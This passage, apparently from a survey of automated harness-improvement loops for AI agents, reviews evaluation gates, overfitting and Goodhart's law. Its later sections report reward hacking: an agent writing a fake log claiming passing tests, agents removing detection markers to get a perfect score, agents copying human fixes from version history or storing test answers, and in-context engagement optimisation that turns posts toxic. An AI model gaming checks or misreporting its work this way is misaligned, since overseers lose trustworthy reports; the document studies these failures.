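Here $c_i$ is the evaluator's reason for rejecting the run, $m_i$ is the agent's habit behind the failure, and $q_i$ describes the part that habit played in the failure. Two failures share a group only if all three match. Suppose two of the delivery company's support conversations fail because the ticket was still open when time ran out. In one, the agent looked up the same order forty times. In the other, it waited for a courier who never replied. The evaluator gives the same reason for both, but code that interrupts repeated lookups would help only with the first. The loop then sorts the groups by size and by how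 likely a harness edit is to help.

Another method is to compare a passing run and a failing run of the same task and find where they diverge. If the model is also the same, the difference comes from chance or from a change in the harness between runs. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, run every task at least twice, partly to get such pairs.

A program can also trace an error backwards. If a test fails at step 30 because a value is missing, the program follows the data back to the step that wrote or misread it, perhaps step 6. Shah and Kathrotia describe a visual version for agents that operate a desktop. If the screenshots before and after a click are identical, the click did nothing, and the error may have started there.

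Some systems ask the agent what held it back. An agent's account of its own failure can be wrong, so HarnessCompass keeps only the complaints that events in the trace support. According to Shah and Kathrotia, these reports exposed clumsy tools that did not show up in the outcome logs.

The loop must also decide whether to edit the harness at all. Shah and Kathrotia count correct reasoning in a failed run, or success on any retry, as a sign that the model is capable of the task. Success on a retry is a rather weak sign, since a model that succeeds once in five tries may just have been lucky. Even when the weakness is in the model, the right kind of harness edit can compensate for it. When a small model loses track of its work or repeats failing commands, extra prompt rules often make it worse, but code that counts the repeats and interrupts them helps.

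### Full traces compared with scores alone

All these methods need detailed traces, which take a lot of compute to read. Many earlier optimizers gave the proposer, the model that writes the edits, only scores or short summaries. Lee and colleagues tested whether that is enough. Their proposer, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, can access a folder with the code, scores and traces of every harness tried so far. In their most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round.

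In the text classification test, the base model received labelled examples one at a time and had to predict criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, or the starting materials of chemical reactions. The harness selected which examples to store and show. The table gives accuracy on the tasks used for the search.

| What the proposer could read | Median harness | Best harness |
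| --- | --- | --- |
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Summaries hardly helped, probably because the writer has to decide what matters before anyone knows what caused the failure. The experiment covers only one kind of task, but the gap is large.

On separate test examples, the selected harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-designed harness in the comparison. Most of that lead comes from the legal cases, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. The selected harness did slightly worse than ACE on the chemistry examples, but it led by 73.1% to 70.2% on nine datasets that the search had never used.

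In a second experiment, the loop designed a harness that looks up solved problems before attempting olympiad mathematics. The harness raised the average score across five base models from 34.1% to 38.8% on 200 new problems. Ordinary keyword search reached 37.5%, so most of the gain came from looking up solutions rather than from the harness's search method.

In a third experiment, the proposer used the history to improve a harness for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 jobs that an agent carries out on a command line, such as compiling an old program. Early on, it combined changes to the harness's structure with changes to the prompt, and two candidates got worse. According to its own records, the proposer noticed that both candidates contained the same prompt change, which their scores alone could not have shown. It then tested the structural changes separately, and later switched to a safer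 addition that produced the best harness of the run.

### One failure from trace to patch to test

In Meta-Harness, a strong model edits another model's harness. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a model can repair its own harness. Their starting harness had a short prompt and basic tools for files and shell commands. One of their base models, the small open-weight Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, solved only 18% of the Terminal-Bench tasks they used.

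In one recorded run of a task called extract-elf, the agent had to write a script that extracts data from a program file. It created the script, but several attempts to edit and overwrite it failed. After more attempts at the same file, the agent deleted the script and stopped. The evaluator rejected the run because a required file was missing.

The model received groups of failures like this one, along with the editable parts of the harness and a list of earlier attempts. One of its edits added a short piece of code that runs between the agent's steps. If a tool call has failed, the code adds a message telling the agent to stop exploring, find the missing file and create it immediately. Three other edits remained in the final harness. They added instructions to check for missing software first, never repeat a failed command unchanged, and never explore for more than three steps without changing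 something.

The agent ran extract-elf again with all four edits in place. It recreated the script, corrected how it read the file, wrote and checked the output, and left everything where the evaluator would look for it.

The patch reports a missing file, but its code appears to respond to any tool error, and the errors in the original trace came from editing a file that existed. The message may have helped simply by reminding the agent what it had to deliver. A single rerun with four edits can't show which edits mattered, so the loop needs a wider test before it keeps an edit.

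### The acceptance gate

Zhang and colleagues ran each candidate on two sets of tasks. The proposer read traces from one set and never saw the other. If $\Delta_{in}$ is the change in the number of passes on the visible tasks and $\Delta_{ho}$ the change on the hidden ones, the loop accepts an edit when

$$\Delta_{in} \ge 0, \qquad \Delta_{ho} \ge 0, \qquad \max(\Delta_{in}, \Delta_{ho}) > 0$$

To pass, an edit must help on at least one of the two sets and hurt on neither. The loop merges all the edits that pass in a round and starts the next round from the result.

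| Base model | Visible tasks, before and after | Hidden tasks, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |

In the Terminal-Bench 2.0 results, the hidden tasks that Zhang and colleagues call "held-out" are validation tasks, because they helped decide which edits were kept. Any edit that lowered the hidden score would have been rejected, so the rise in that score is partly a result of the selection rule. The set is also small. The percentages correspond to 21 hidden tasks with two attempts each, so MiniMax's 21-point gain is nine more successful attempts out of 42.

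The gate also accepts many edits that do nothing. If an edit has no effect and chance is equally likely to move each score up or down, both scores rise about a quarter of the time, and ties make acceptance slightly more likely than that. Repeating the tests doesn't solve this, because the rule accepts any increase, however small. InterEvolve's stricter rule for robot rewards required an improvement larger than the random variation between tests.

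The evidence is stronger on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps where agents handle payments, music and messages. On 90 hidden tasks, GLM-5's score rose from 41.1% to 77.8%. One new rule required the agent to read every page of a list before acting on it. In one task, MiniMax's starting harness had requested payment from seven people, although four had already paid. After a similar edit, the agent read all the transactions and asked only the remaining three. Another rule specified when GLM-5 should give a written answer and when it should only act. That rule may partly reflect how AppWorld grades its tasks, so some of the gain might not carry over elsewhere.

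GLM-5 improved by only one successful attempt out of 66 on 33 hidden tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real Python problems that the Gödel machines used.

The three models needed different harness fixes. On Terminal-Bench, MiniMax's new harness included an instruction to create the required file early, and it interrupted the model after 50 tool messages. GLM-5's harness included an instruction to make environment changes permanent, because settings from one shell command were disappearing before the next. A harness tuned to one model may therefore work poorly with another.

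### Edits that come with a prediction

Lin and colleagues use the next round of tests to judge both an edit and the diagnosis behind it. For each edit, the proposer records the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks the edit should fix and those it might break. After the next round, the loop compares this prediction with the results and reverts edits that did not work. Every part of the harness is a separate file, so the loop can undo one edit without losing the others. The proposer cannot write to the evaluator, the logs or the model's settings.

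Ten rounds with GPT-5.4 as the base model took about 32 hours and raised the Terminal-Bench 2 score from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex, OpenAI's hand-designed coding harness, scored 71.9%.

The proposer was better at predicting fixes than regressions. On average, 33.7% of the tasks it expected to fix did improve, and it had named 51.4% of all the tasks that improved. Random guesses would have given 6.5% and 10.6%. Of the tasks it expected to get worse, 11.8% did, and it had named 11.1% of all the tasks that got worse, compared with 5.6% and 5.4% for random guesses.

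The comparison with random guessing probably makes the fix predictions look better than they are. The baselines appear to come from guessing among all 89 tasks, but only failing tasks can improve. Roughly a quarter of attempts failed, so guessing only among failing tasks would have been right perhaps a quarter of the time, not far below 33.7%. Limiting the regression guesses to passing tasks would change that baseline little, because most tasks were passing. The proposer may have some ability to predict both fixes and regressions, but not enough to replace rerunning the old tasks.

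Lin and colleagues also put each part of the final harness into the starting harness by itself. The long-term memory scored 75.3%, the tools 73.0%, and the middleware (code that runs between steps) 71.9%. The system prompt scored 67.4%, which was lower than the starting harness. The prompt's instructions may have depended on the other parts, and the drop is only about two tasks.

The separate gains add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained 7.3. On the 30 hardest tasks, memory alone scored 63.3% and the full harness 53.3%. Lin and colleagues explain that several parts made the agent check its work, and the repeated checks used up its steps. A gate that tests each edit separately would miss this kind of interference.

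Selection and final scoring used the same 89 tasks. The harness also raised the scores of three base models from other companies on those tasks, by 5.1 to 10.1 points, which is decent evidence that it isn't specific to GPT-5.4. The evidence that it works on new tasks is weaker. On SWE-bench Verified it solved 75.6%, compared with 75.2% for the starting harness, a difference of two tasks out of 500, though it used 12% fewer tokens.

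### Text rules, full rewrites and gated edits

Shah and Kathrotia compared several ways of editing the same starting harness in a bug-fixing experiment with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 40 test bugs came from SWE-bench Lite, with 20 from sympy, the project used in the search, and 20 from Django.

| Method | Runs used in the search | Test bugs fixed, of 40 | Tokens per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting harness, one try | 0 | 2 | 114,800 |
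| Starting harness, best of three tries | 0 | 2 | 237,600 |
| Learned text rules only | 24 | 1 | 60,500 |
| Full rewrite, no gate | 24 | 17 | 451,600 |
| One part at a time, with a gate | 100 | 16 | 46,700 |

Extra tries didn't help because the agent filled its context with whole files every time. The gated loop fixed this with code that shortens old tool outputs and shows files in sections. Another of its edits prevents the agent from finishing until it has changed something, the changed files compile, and a test has succeeded. The full rewrite mostly raised the step limit from 12 to 28 and left recent outputs at full length.

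The accuracy results don't show whether the gated harness or the full rewrite is better, since the gated harness's small lead with the stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, could be chance. With that model too, the gated harness used far fewer tokens per task, 64,800 against 284,700. The experiment also can't show how much the gate itself contributed, because the gated loop had a token cap, edited one part at a time and used about four times as many search runs.

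### How agents create tools and which ones they use

Several of these edits add new tools or repair old ones. In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) followed such tools over ten generations and then counted how often the agents used them. The agents edit themselves without seeing any benchmark task or score. Each generation reads the records of how the previous one edited itself and draws ideas from the difficulties recorded there. Two lineages run side by side and can read each other's records.

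The search tool in the DeepSeek lineages had a typical history, in which agents created, tested and repaired it without any outside score. Long search results were filling the context, so one lineage shortened long lines by keeping only the beginning and the end. This sometimes cut out the text the agent had searched for. The other lineage saw the problem in the records and centred each excerpt on the match. In the next generation, the first lineage reproduced the failure, copied the repair and checked that the match was now visible.

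Yang and colleagues then gave the final agents 269 benchmark tasks. The table shows the share of tasks in which each lineage's agent used a tool at least once.

| Tool | GPT agents | DeepSeek agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace an exact piece of text | 77%, 79% | 73%, 71% |
| View a range of lines | 39%, 42% | 29%, 39% |
| Search text | 8%, 9% | 22%, 26% |
| View a range of characters | 0.4%, 0% | not created |
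| Read records of earlier self-edits | 0%, 0% | not created |

Within the first three generations, the GPT agents created the two most popular tools, which are much the same as those the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents wrote for themselves. From the sixth generation on, most of the GPT agents' work went into the record reader, which no benchmark task required. The reader did help them edit themselves, since one lineage used it to find and copy the other's search tool. But without outside tasks, the search process seems to drift towards tools that serve the process itself.

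The average benchmark score of the two lineages still rose in all six combinations of model and benchmark, though one DeepSeek agent got slightly worse on one benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the two GPT agents went from 43.8% to 55.1% and 44.9%, and the two DeepSeek agents from 65.2% to 73.0% and 71.9%. The searches cost $6.52 and $4.03, less than the score-guided searches run for comparison. Yang and colleagues ran only one search per model, so luck may explain some of the differences. The most likely explanation for the gains is that the starting agent lacked a few basic tools, a gap that a competent programmer would notice without a benchmark.

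Unused tools usually stay in the harness, where they can hurt performance. Shah and Kathrotia report that overlapping tool descriptions can make a model perform worse than it does with a plain shell. Some loops therefore check that new code gets executed, and some delete code that doesn't. Deletion can remove code needed for rare emergencies, because that code also looks unused.

*EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tests how agents perform as their harness grows. It takes existing benchmarks and adds tools, skills or additional agents in stages, from the most essential to the rarely needed. Each task enters at the first stage where the available tools make it possible. The tasks and their grading stay the same, so failing a task that the agent solved at an earlier stage shows an effect of the larger harness. The paper reports such losses and calls them "harness-induced forgetting", although the model's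 weights haven't changed and it is instead choosing worse among more options. A loop that tests a new tool only on the tasks it was meant for would miss these losses.

### Does harness search beat simply trying again?

A harness loop runs the same tasks many times, and an agent that gets many tries will solve more tasks even if nothing about it improves. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares harness search with plain repetition on the same budget of five rounds or tries per task. It uses Lin and colleagues' system on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three base models. The table shows the average scores.

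| Method | Agent picks its answer without tests | At least one of five tries passes the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting harness, one try | 68.2% | – |
| Independent tries | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Each try revises the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Repeated tries did better in both columns. One objection is that a company pays for harness search once and can then use the result on thousands of tasks, while five tries cost five times as much on every task. The objection holds only if the evolved harness also improves results on new tasks, so Wang and colleagues tested that too. They evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

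This result is a serious problem for earlier claims, since the Terminal-Bench scores in both *Meta-Harness* and *Agentic Harness Engineering* come from the tasks used in the search. Lee and colleagues defend this by arguing that 89 tasks are too few to divide. They also checked their harnesses for text copied from particular tasks, but a harness can fit a benchmark closely without copying from it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a similar result from the developers of RRSI, whose unrestricted search scored highest on the tasks it used but gained almost nothing on other tasks.

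But the test doesn't prove that harness search is useless, because with 34 test tasks and two runs it could easily miss a gain of a few points. Wang and colleagues also used a reduced version of the system, with half as many rounds, one run per task instead of at least two, and no component for collecting ideas from public coding agents. They suggest that Terminal-Bench may be a poor place to look for gains, because a shell and a short prompt are enough for most tasks current models can solve.

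ARC-AGI-3 consists of small visual games whose rules the agent has to discover. Agents that could rewrite their harness while playing averaged 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra, compared with 43.3 and 21.1 for repeated play in a fixed harness. The agents wrote tools such as one that compares two screens to show what an action changed. On a second set of games, the gains were 13% and 8.5%. These harnesses adapt to one game at a time, so the result is stronger evidence for editing during a task than for a single harness that works better everywhere. Editing during a task may also become less necessary as models improve. An existing harness that evolves only its memory has reportedly achieved perfect scores on the same 25 ARC-AGI-3 games with the newer Claude Opus 5.0.

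*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) provides the best evidence for general gains. Each round used new tasks from five benchmarks, and the final test used tasks that had not been used in the search. Xu also limited how much code each round could add, lowering the limit from 500 lines to 100, because early runs without a limit had accumulated tricks for individual tasks.

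Starting from a 49-line harness, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each gained about 5 points on the unseen tasks, more than chance would explain. Three separate runs with GPT-5.6 Sol ended within a point of one another, and Terminal-Bench scores improved in all three. These results contradict the idea that harness search only memorizes its tasks. But the starting harness was very simple, with no time limits on commands and no way to shorten long outputs. The evolved harnesses performed about as well as Codex and Claude Code, so the search roughly recovered what engineers had already built. On five other benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness gained 12.5 points on average, but nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark.

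Weaker models benefited less. GLM-5.3-Flash gained under 2 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna ended below its starting score. In these runs each model edited its own harness, so a poor result could mean that the model writes bad edits or makes poor use of good ones. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which mid-sized models wrote edits about as useful as those of the strongest models. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which leaves the whole search to the model, found clear differences between the models in 7 of 10 pairs, and newer releases generally did better. Both findings may hold, because the experiments with mid-sized models tested updates to prompts and skills, and planning an entire search is harder than writing one good edit.

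## What happens when one imperfect score is optimised for many rounds

A harness loop keeps the versions that score best, and after many rounds the score may have risen much more than the agent has improved. The winning version may have been lucky, learned the specific test tasks, or found a way to score well that doesn't serve the score's purpose. Testing on new tasks exposes the first two problems, but a harness that games the score can keep doing so on any task.

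### Selecting on luck

Suppose a loop produces 100 harnesses, each with a true pass rate of 50%, and tests each of them once on 50 tasks. Chance spreads their scores around 50% with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 50}$, or about 7.1 percentage points. By the normal approximation, the highest of 100 such scores is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The top-scoring harness will therefore score about 68%, although it is no better than the other 99.

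The table gives the best score to expect when every harness has a true pass rate of 50%.

| Harnesses tested | 50 tasks each | 500 tasks each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 61% | 53% |
| 100 | 68% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 57% |

Ten times as many tasks cut the illusory gain to about a third, but they also cost ten times as much to run.

Luck in one round also affects later ones, because the lucky harness becomes a parent and its inflated score becomes the one to beat. If the record stands at 34 tasks out of 50, a harness that really solves 60% of tasks has about a 10% chance of beating it in a single test, so the loop will probably reject a real improvement of ten points.

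One remedy is to test the winner again on new tasks, where its score should fall back to about 50%. This works once, but a loop that retests its ten best harnesses and keeps the one with the highest retest score is selecting for luck again.

### Learning the test

The retest needs new tasks because a harness can do well on familiar tasks every time without improving on others. Suppose many of the delivery company's test requests happen to be about missing drinks. The loop might add a rule listing the prices of common drinks, and rerunning the same requests would show the gain again, even if the harness handled other requests no better.

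In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a harness's improvement survives a change of benchmark. They ran five methods from the same starting harness, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the base model. The methods were *Meta-Harness*, *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the more recent TTHE and HarnessX, and their own, RRSI. Each method searched on 120 legal tasks from the Harvey LAB benchmark. The researchers then tested the resulting harnesses on 40 other Harvey LAB tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work.

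| Method | Tasks used in the search | Unseen tasks, same benchmark | Average of three other benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

All five evolved harnesses scored higher on the unseen legal tasks, by 1.6 to 2.3 points, so the gains did not come only from memorization of the 120 tasks used in the search. But on the other benchmarks, the four older methods gained at most a point, and two of them fell below the starting harness. Their changes apparently suited Harvey LAB in particular, which testing only on held-out tasks from that benchmark would not have shown. This may matter less for an agent with a narrow use, such as the delivery company's, which handles only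 support requests, but next year's requests will also differ from this year's.

Some agents can get a test's answers directly, so they don't need to learn the test. Shah and Kathrotia cite coding agents that searched a project's version history for the fix a human had already written. They also cite evolved programs that stored the answers to the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. Telling the agents not to cheat reduced these shortcuts, but a written rule can't block them. Shah and Kathrotia recommend deleting the history, cutting off network access and grading on hidden tests. Removing the history and network access makes the test less realistic, since working programmers use both.

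### The gap between the proxy and the purpose

Unlimited new tasks would remove luck and overfitting, but not an error in the scoring rule. If the delivery company scores a harness by how few customers contact the company again, a harness that drives customers away will score well on every new batch of requests.

Let $V$ be a harness's true value, $X$ the error in the scoring rule, and $U = V + X$ the proxy score. Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent and that both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the expected true value behind a given score. With both means at zero, it becomes

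$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}\, u = \frac{u}{2}$$

The proxy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the best of 10 candidates has an expected proxy of about 1.54 × 1.41, or 2.2. This rises to 3.5 for the best of 100 and 4.6 for the best of 1,000. The expected true values are half as large, at 1.1, 1.8 and 2.3. If the error had four times the variance of the true value, only a fifth of the apparent gain would be real. The expected true value still rises with the number of candidates, so in this model a long search gains less than the proxy suggests but never does harm.

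That result depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. Suppose instead that one harness in 1,000 also contains a shortcut that gives it a proxy score of 10 regardless of its true value.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one has the shortcut | Expected true value of the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.8 |
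| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.0 |

A search through 100 candidates probably won't find the shortcut, but a search through 10,000 almost certainly will, and the harness it selects will then be no better on average than one picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result about heavy-tailed errors. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then under slightly stronger technical conditions

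$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

As the passing score $t$ rises, the average true value $V$ of the candidates that pass approaches the average for all candidates. A huge score almost always comes from one huge error, so it gives no information about $V$. If the errors instead have sufficiently light tails and $V$ has no upper limit, the average for passing candidates grows without bound.

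The assumption that the goal and the error are independent is doubtful in practice, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped this assumption and found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect if the goal and the error both have light tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that with heavier tails, further optimization can do harm, because the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated when errors follow a power law.

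Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are trained to predict the answers people prefer. The larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed on text that a chat model had written. That is mildly reassuring for anyone training on such rewards, but harness loops usually optimize a pass rate. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so it has no heavy tail, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe in their theorems. It doesn't prevent the one in the table, where the shortcut's score is also bounded, because a harness that reaches 100% by a shortcut still outscores any harness that reaches 80% without one.

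### Goodhart's law and its variants

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular wording of Goodhart's law came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which the delivery company's support agent can illustrate.

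- **Regressional.** The score is the true value plus noise, so the winner owes part of its score to the noise. The calculation with two normal distributions is an example.
- **Extremal.** The score tracks the true value in the ordinary range but not far outside it. Customers may like a two-sentence explanation better than a one-sentence one, and still hate a two-page one.
- **Causal.** The score and the true value go together, but raising the score doesn't raise the true value. Customers often write "thanks" after a good answer, so an agent that asks them to write it gets more thanks and solves no more problems.
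- **Adversarial.** The agent manipulates the measure itself, for instance by changing how the log records repeat contacts.

Regressional errors are the least troublesome. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a Bayesian correction that pulls each noisy score towards typical values. If all the candidates' scores are equally noisy, this removes the bias from the forecast but doesn't change which candidate wins. The paper describes extremal errors as more frightening, because an optimizer can behave well in ordinary conditions and then very differently in new ones, with little or no warning.

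### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how the true score changes as optimization continues. Human judgments were too expensive for this, so they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They used it to compare pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those comparisons. They then optimized against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

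They used two ways of optimizing. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself trains on the proxy's scores. To measure the amount of optimization, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far the optimized output has moved from the model's ordinary output. For best-of-$n$ it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

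$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and on the method of optimization. The first curve rises, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the peak would be at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. The proxy's own score goes on rising after the peak, so it gives no sign that the answers are getting worse.

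The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data made the decline milder. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Penalising the KL divergence, a common precaution in reinforcement learning, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to extremal errors, since the proxy has to judge answers unlike any it trained on.

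They also calculated what should happen if people supply new judgments during the run and the researchers retrain the proxy. If the distance $d$ consists of $k$ equal stages, each with a fresh proxy, and the coefficients stay the same, the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Refreshing the proxy therefore adds $\beta d \log k$ to the true score. The refresh reduces losses from extremal errors but not from ordinary noise, and the formula must break down when $k$ is very large. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. It is an early argument for replacing the evaluator during a run, though it assumes that the new judgments come from people. (The Red Queen Gödel Machine has a further motive, which is that progress can level off under a fixed evaluator.)

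Some training methods learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods overoptimize too, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits their results well. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the law. In their model, the true gain can be no larger than

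$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among the answers, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise this ceiling, and only more data can. The data help very slowly. Ignoring the constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by about 41%.

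Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and a straight line explained 57.1%. The experiment clearly shows diminishing returns but barely distinguishes between the two logarithmic curves.

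All these curves describe a model's answers, so their coefficients don't apply to harness code. But the same limit probably applies to a harness loop that learns its metric from human verdicts. The delivery company's 50 hand-marked conversations could be enough for a short search, but a much longer one would need many times more.

### What happened in real loops

Some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine reported using tools that they had not used. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that wrote a fake log showing that all its tests had passed, instead of running the tests on its code. The log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated it as proof that the code worked.

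The researchers asked the system to fix this fault. They added markers to the text to help a program recognize invented tool output, and scored agents on how little of it the program found. Many of the new agents addressed the fault, but some removed the markers, which the instructions had explicitly forbidden. One of these agents got a perfect score without fixing the fault.

More test tasks would not have exposed this, because without the markers the program would have found nothing on new tasks either. The researchers noticed it by reading the changes, all of which the archive records. Reading them takes human time in proportion to their number. Keeping the markers where the agent could not edit them would have taken less time. The case fits the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues had not expected to see in their 2022 experiments because their models were too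 weak.

Written rules also failed in a much longer series of experiments. *What 1,000+ Harness Experiments Taught Me About Self-Improving Agents* (Henry Pan, writing as megadragon91, May 2026) describes an attempt to have an agent improve a harness for Terminal-Bench. The agent had explicit rules from the start, but hints for particular tasks still entered the harness. This is expected if the loop rewards only the score, because a version that raises its score by breaking a rule will beat one that obeys it.

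An agent can also ruin a result without breaking any rule. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a research agent whose task was to sort items into a hierarchy of groups. One measure of success was coherence, which the agent raised by making the groups smaller. At the deeper levels, many groups contained a single item, and the hierarchy was useless. The engineers limited the number of levels and added another metric, but none of 15 runs, totalling more than 150 iterations, met all three criteria for a usable hierarchy. The paper concludes that the criteria conflicted and that the agent never checked whether its targets were achievable.

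Reward hacking can happen without any change to a model's code or weights. Alexander Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, studied models whose outputs affect the world and then return to them as input. In one example, an agent writes social media posts to attract engagement and sees how its earlier posts did. Over the rounds, the posts get more engagement and also become more toxic, with all the learning happening in the model's context. A fixed set of test questions won't reveal this, because the harm appears only when the model sees the effects of its own output.

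A follow-up by a different group, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), had one language model revise essays while another graded them. The grades went up, but people did not find the essays correspondingly better. The severity of the problem depended on how much context the two models shared. Report-writing agents have since gamed their grading rubrics too. These cases suggest that a harness loop should not use the same model, with the same context, both to write edits and to judge them.

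### RRSI: restricting what the loop may propose and keep

Regularized recursive self-improvement (RRSI) combines several defences against luck and overfitting. Xia and colleagues still let the loop edit any part of the harness, but they restrict how it searches.

The number of separate edits in one candidate shrinks over the run. In round $t$ of $T$, the limit is

$$b_t = b_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(b_{\max} - b_{\min})\big(1 + \cos(\pi t / T)\big)$$

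rounded to a whole number. With a maximum of five and a minimum of one, the limit would be five at the start, three halfway through and one at the end. Large early changes leave room for new ideas, while small later ones make it easier to tell which edit helped. The loop also records every hypothesis it has tested, so that it doesn't keep retesting failed ideas on the same tasks. If progress stalls, it reserves part of the budget for components it has not yet changed.

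Before a candidate runs, a language model reads the edits and rejects any that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. Because this check comes first, a rejected candidate can't earn an inflated score and be kept because of it.

Xia and colleagues first run the unchanged harness several times to measure how much its score varies by chance, and use that variation as a margin. A candidate must score no more than this margin below the best score so far. The margin makes a lucky high score less likely to block a real improvement, and small losses can't add up over many rounds because the comparison is always with the best score.

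When an edit's gain is larger than the noise, the loop allows it to use more tokens, up to a limit that rises with the size of the gain. For example, if the allowance were 5% plus 3% for each point gained, an edit that added four points could use up to 17% more tokens. The loop also marks components that have brought no recent gain as candidates for deletion.

Xia and colleagues tested these restrictions by removing them, again with the legal tasks.

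| Version | Tasks used in the search | Average of three other benchmarks | Million tokens per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| No restrictions | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Restrictions only on what it keeps | 90.7 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| Restrictions only on what it proposes | 91.5 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Full RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The full version scores 2.3 points lower than the unrestricted version on the search tasks and 3.3 points higher on the other benchmarks. It uses 36% fewer tokens than the unrestricted version but 55% more than the starting harness, so some of its improvement comes from extra computation.

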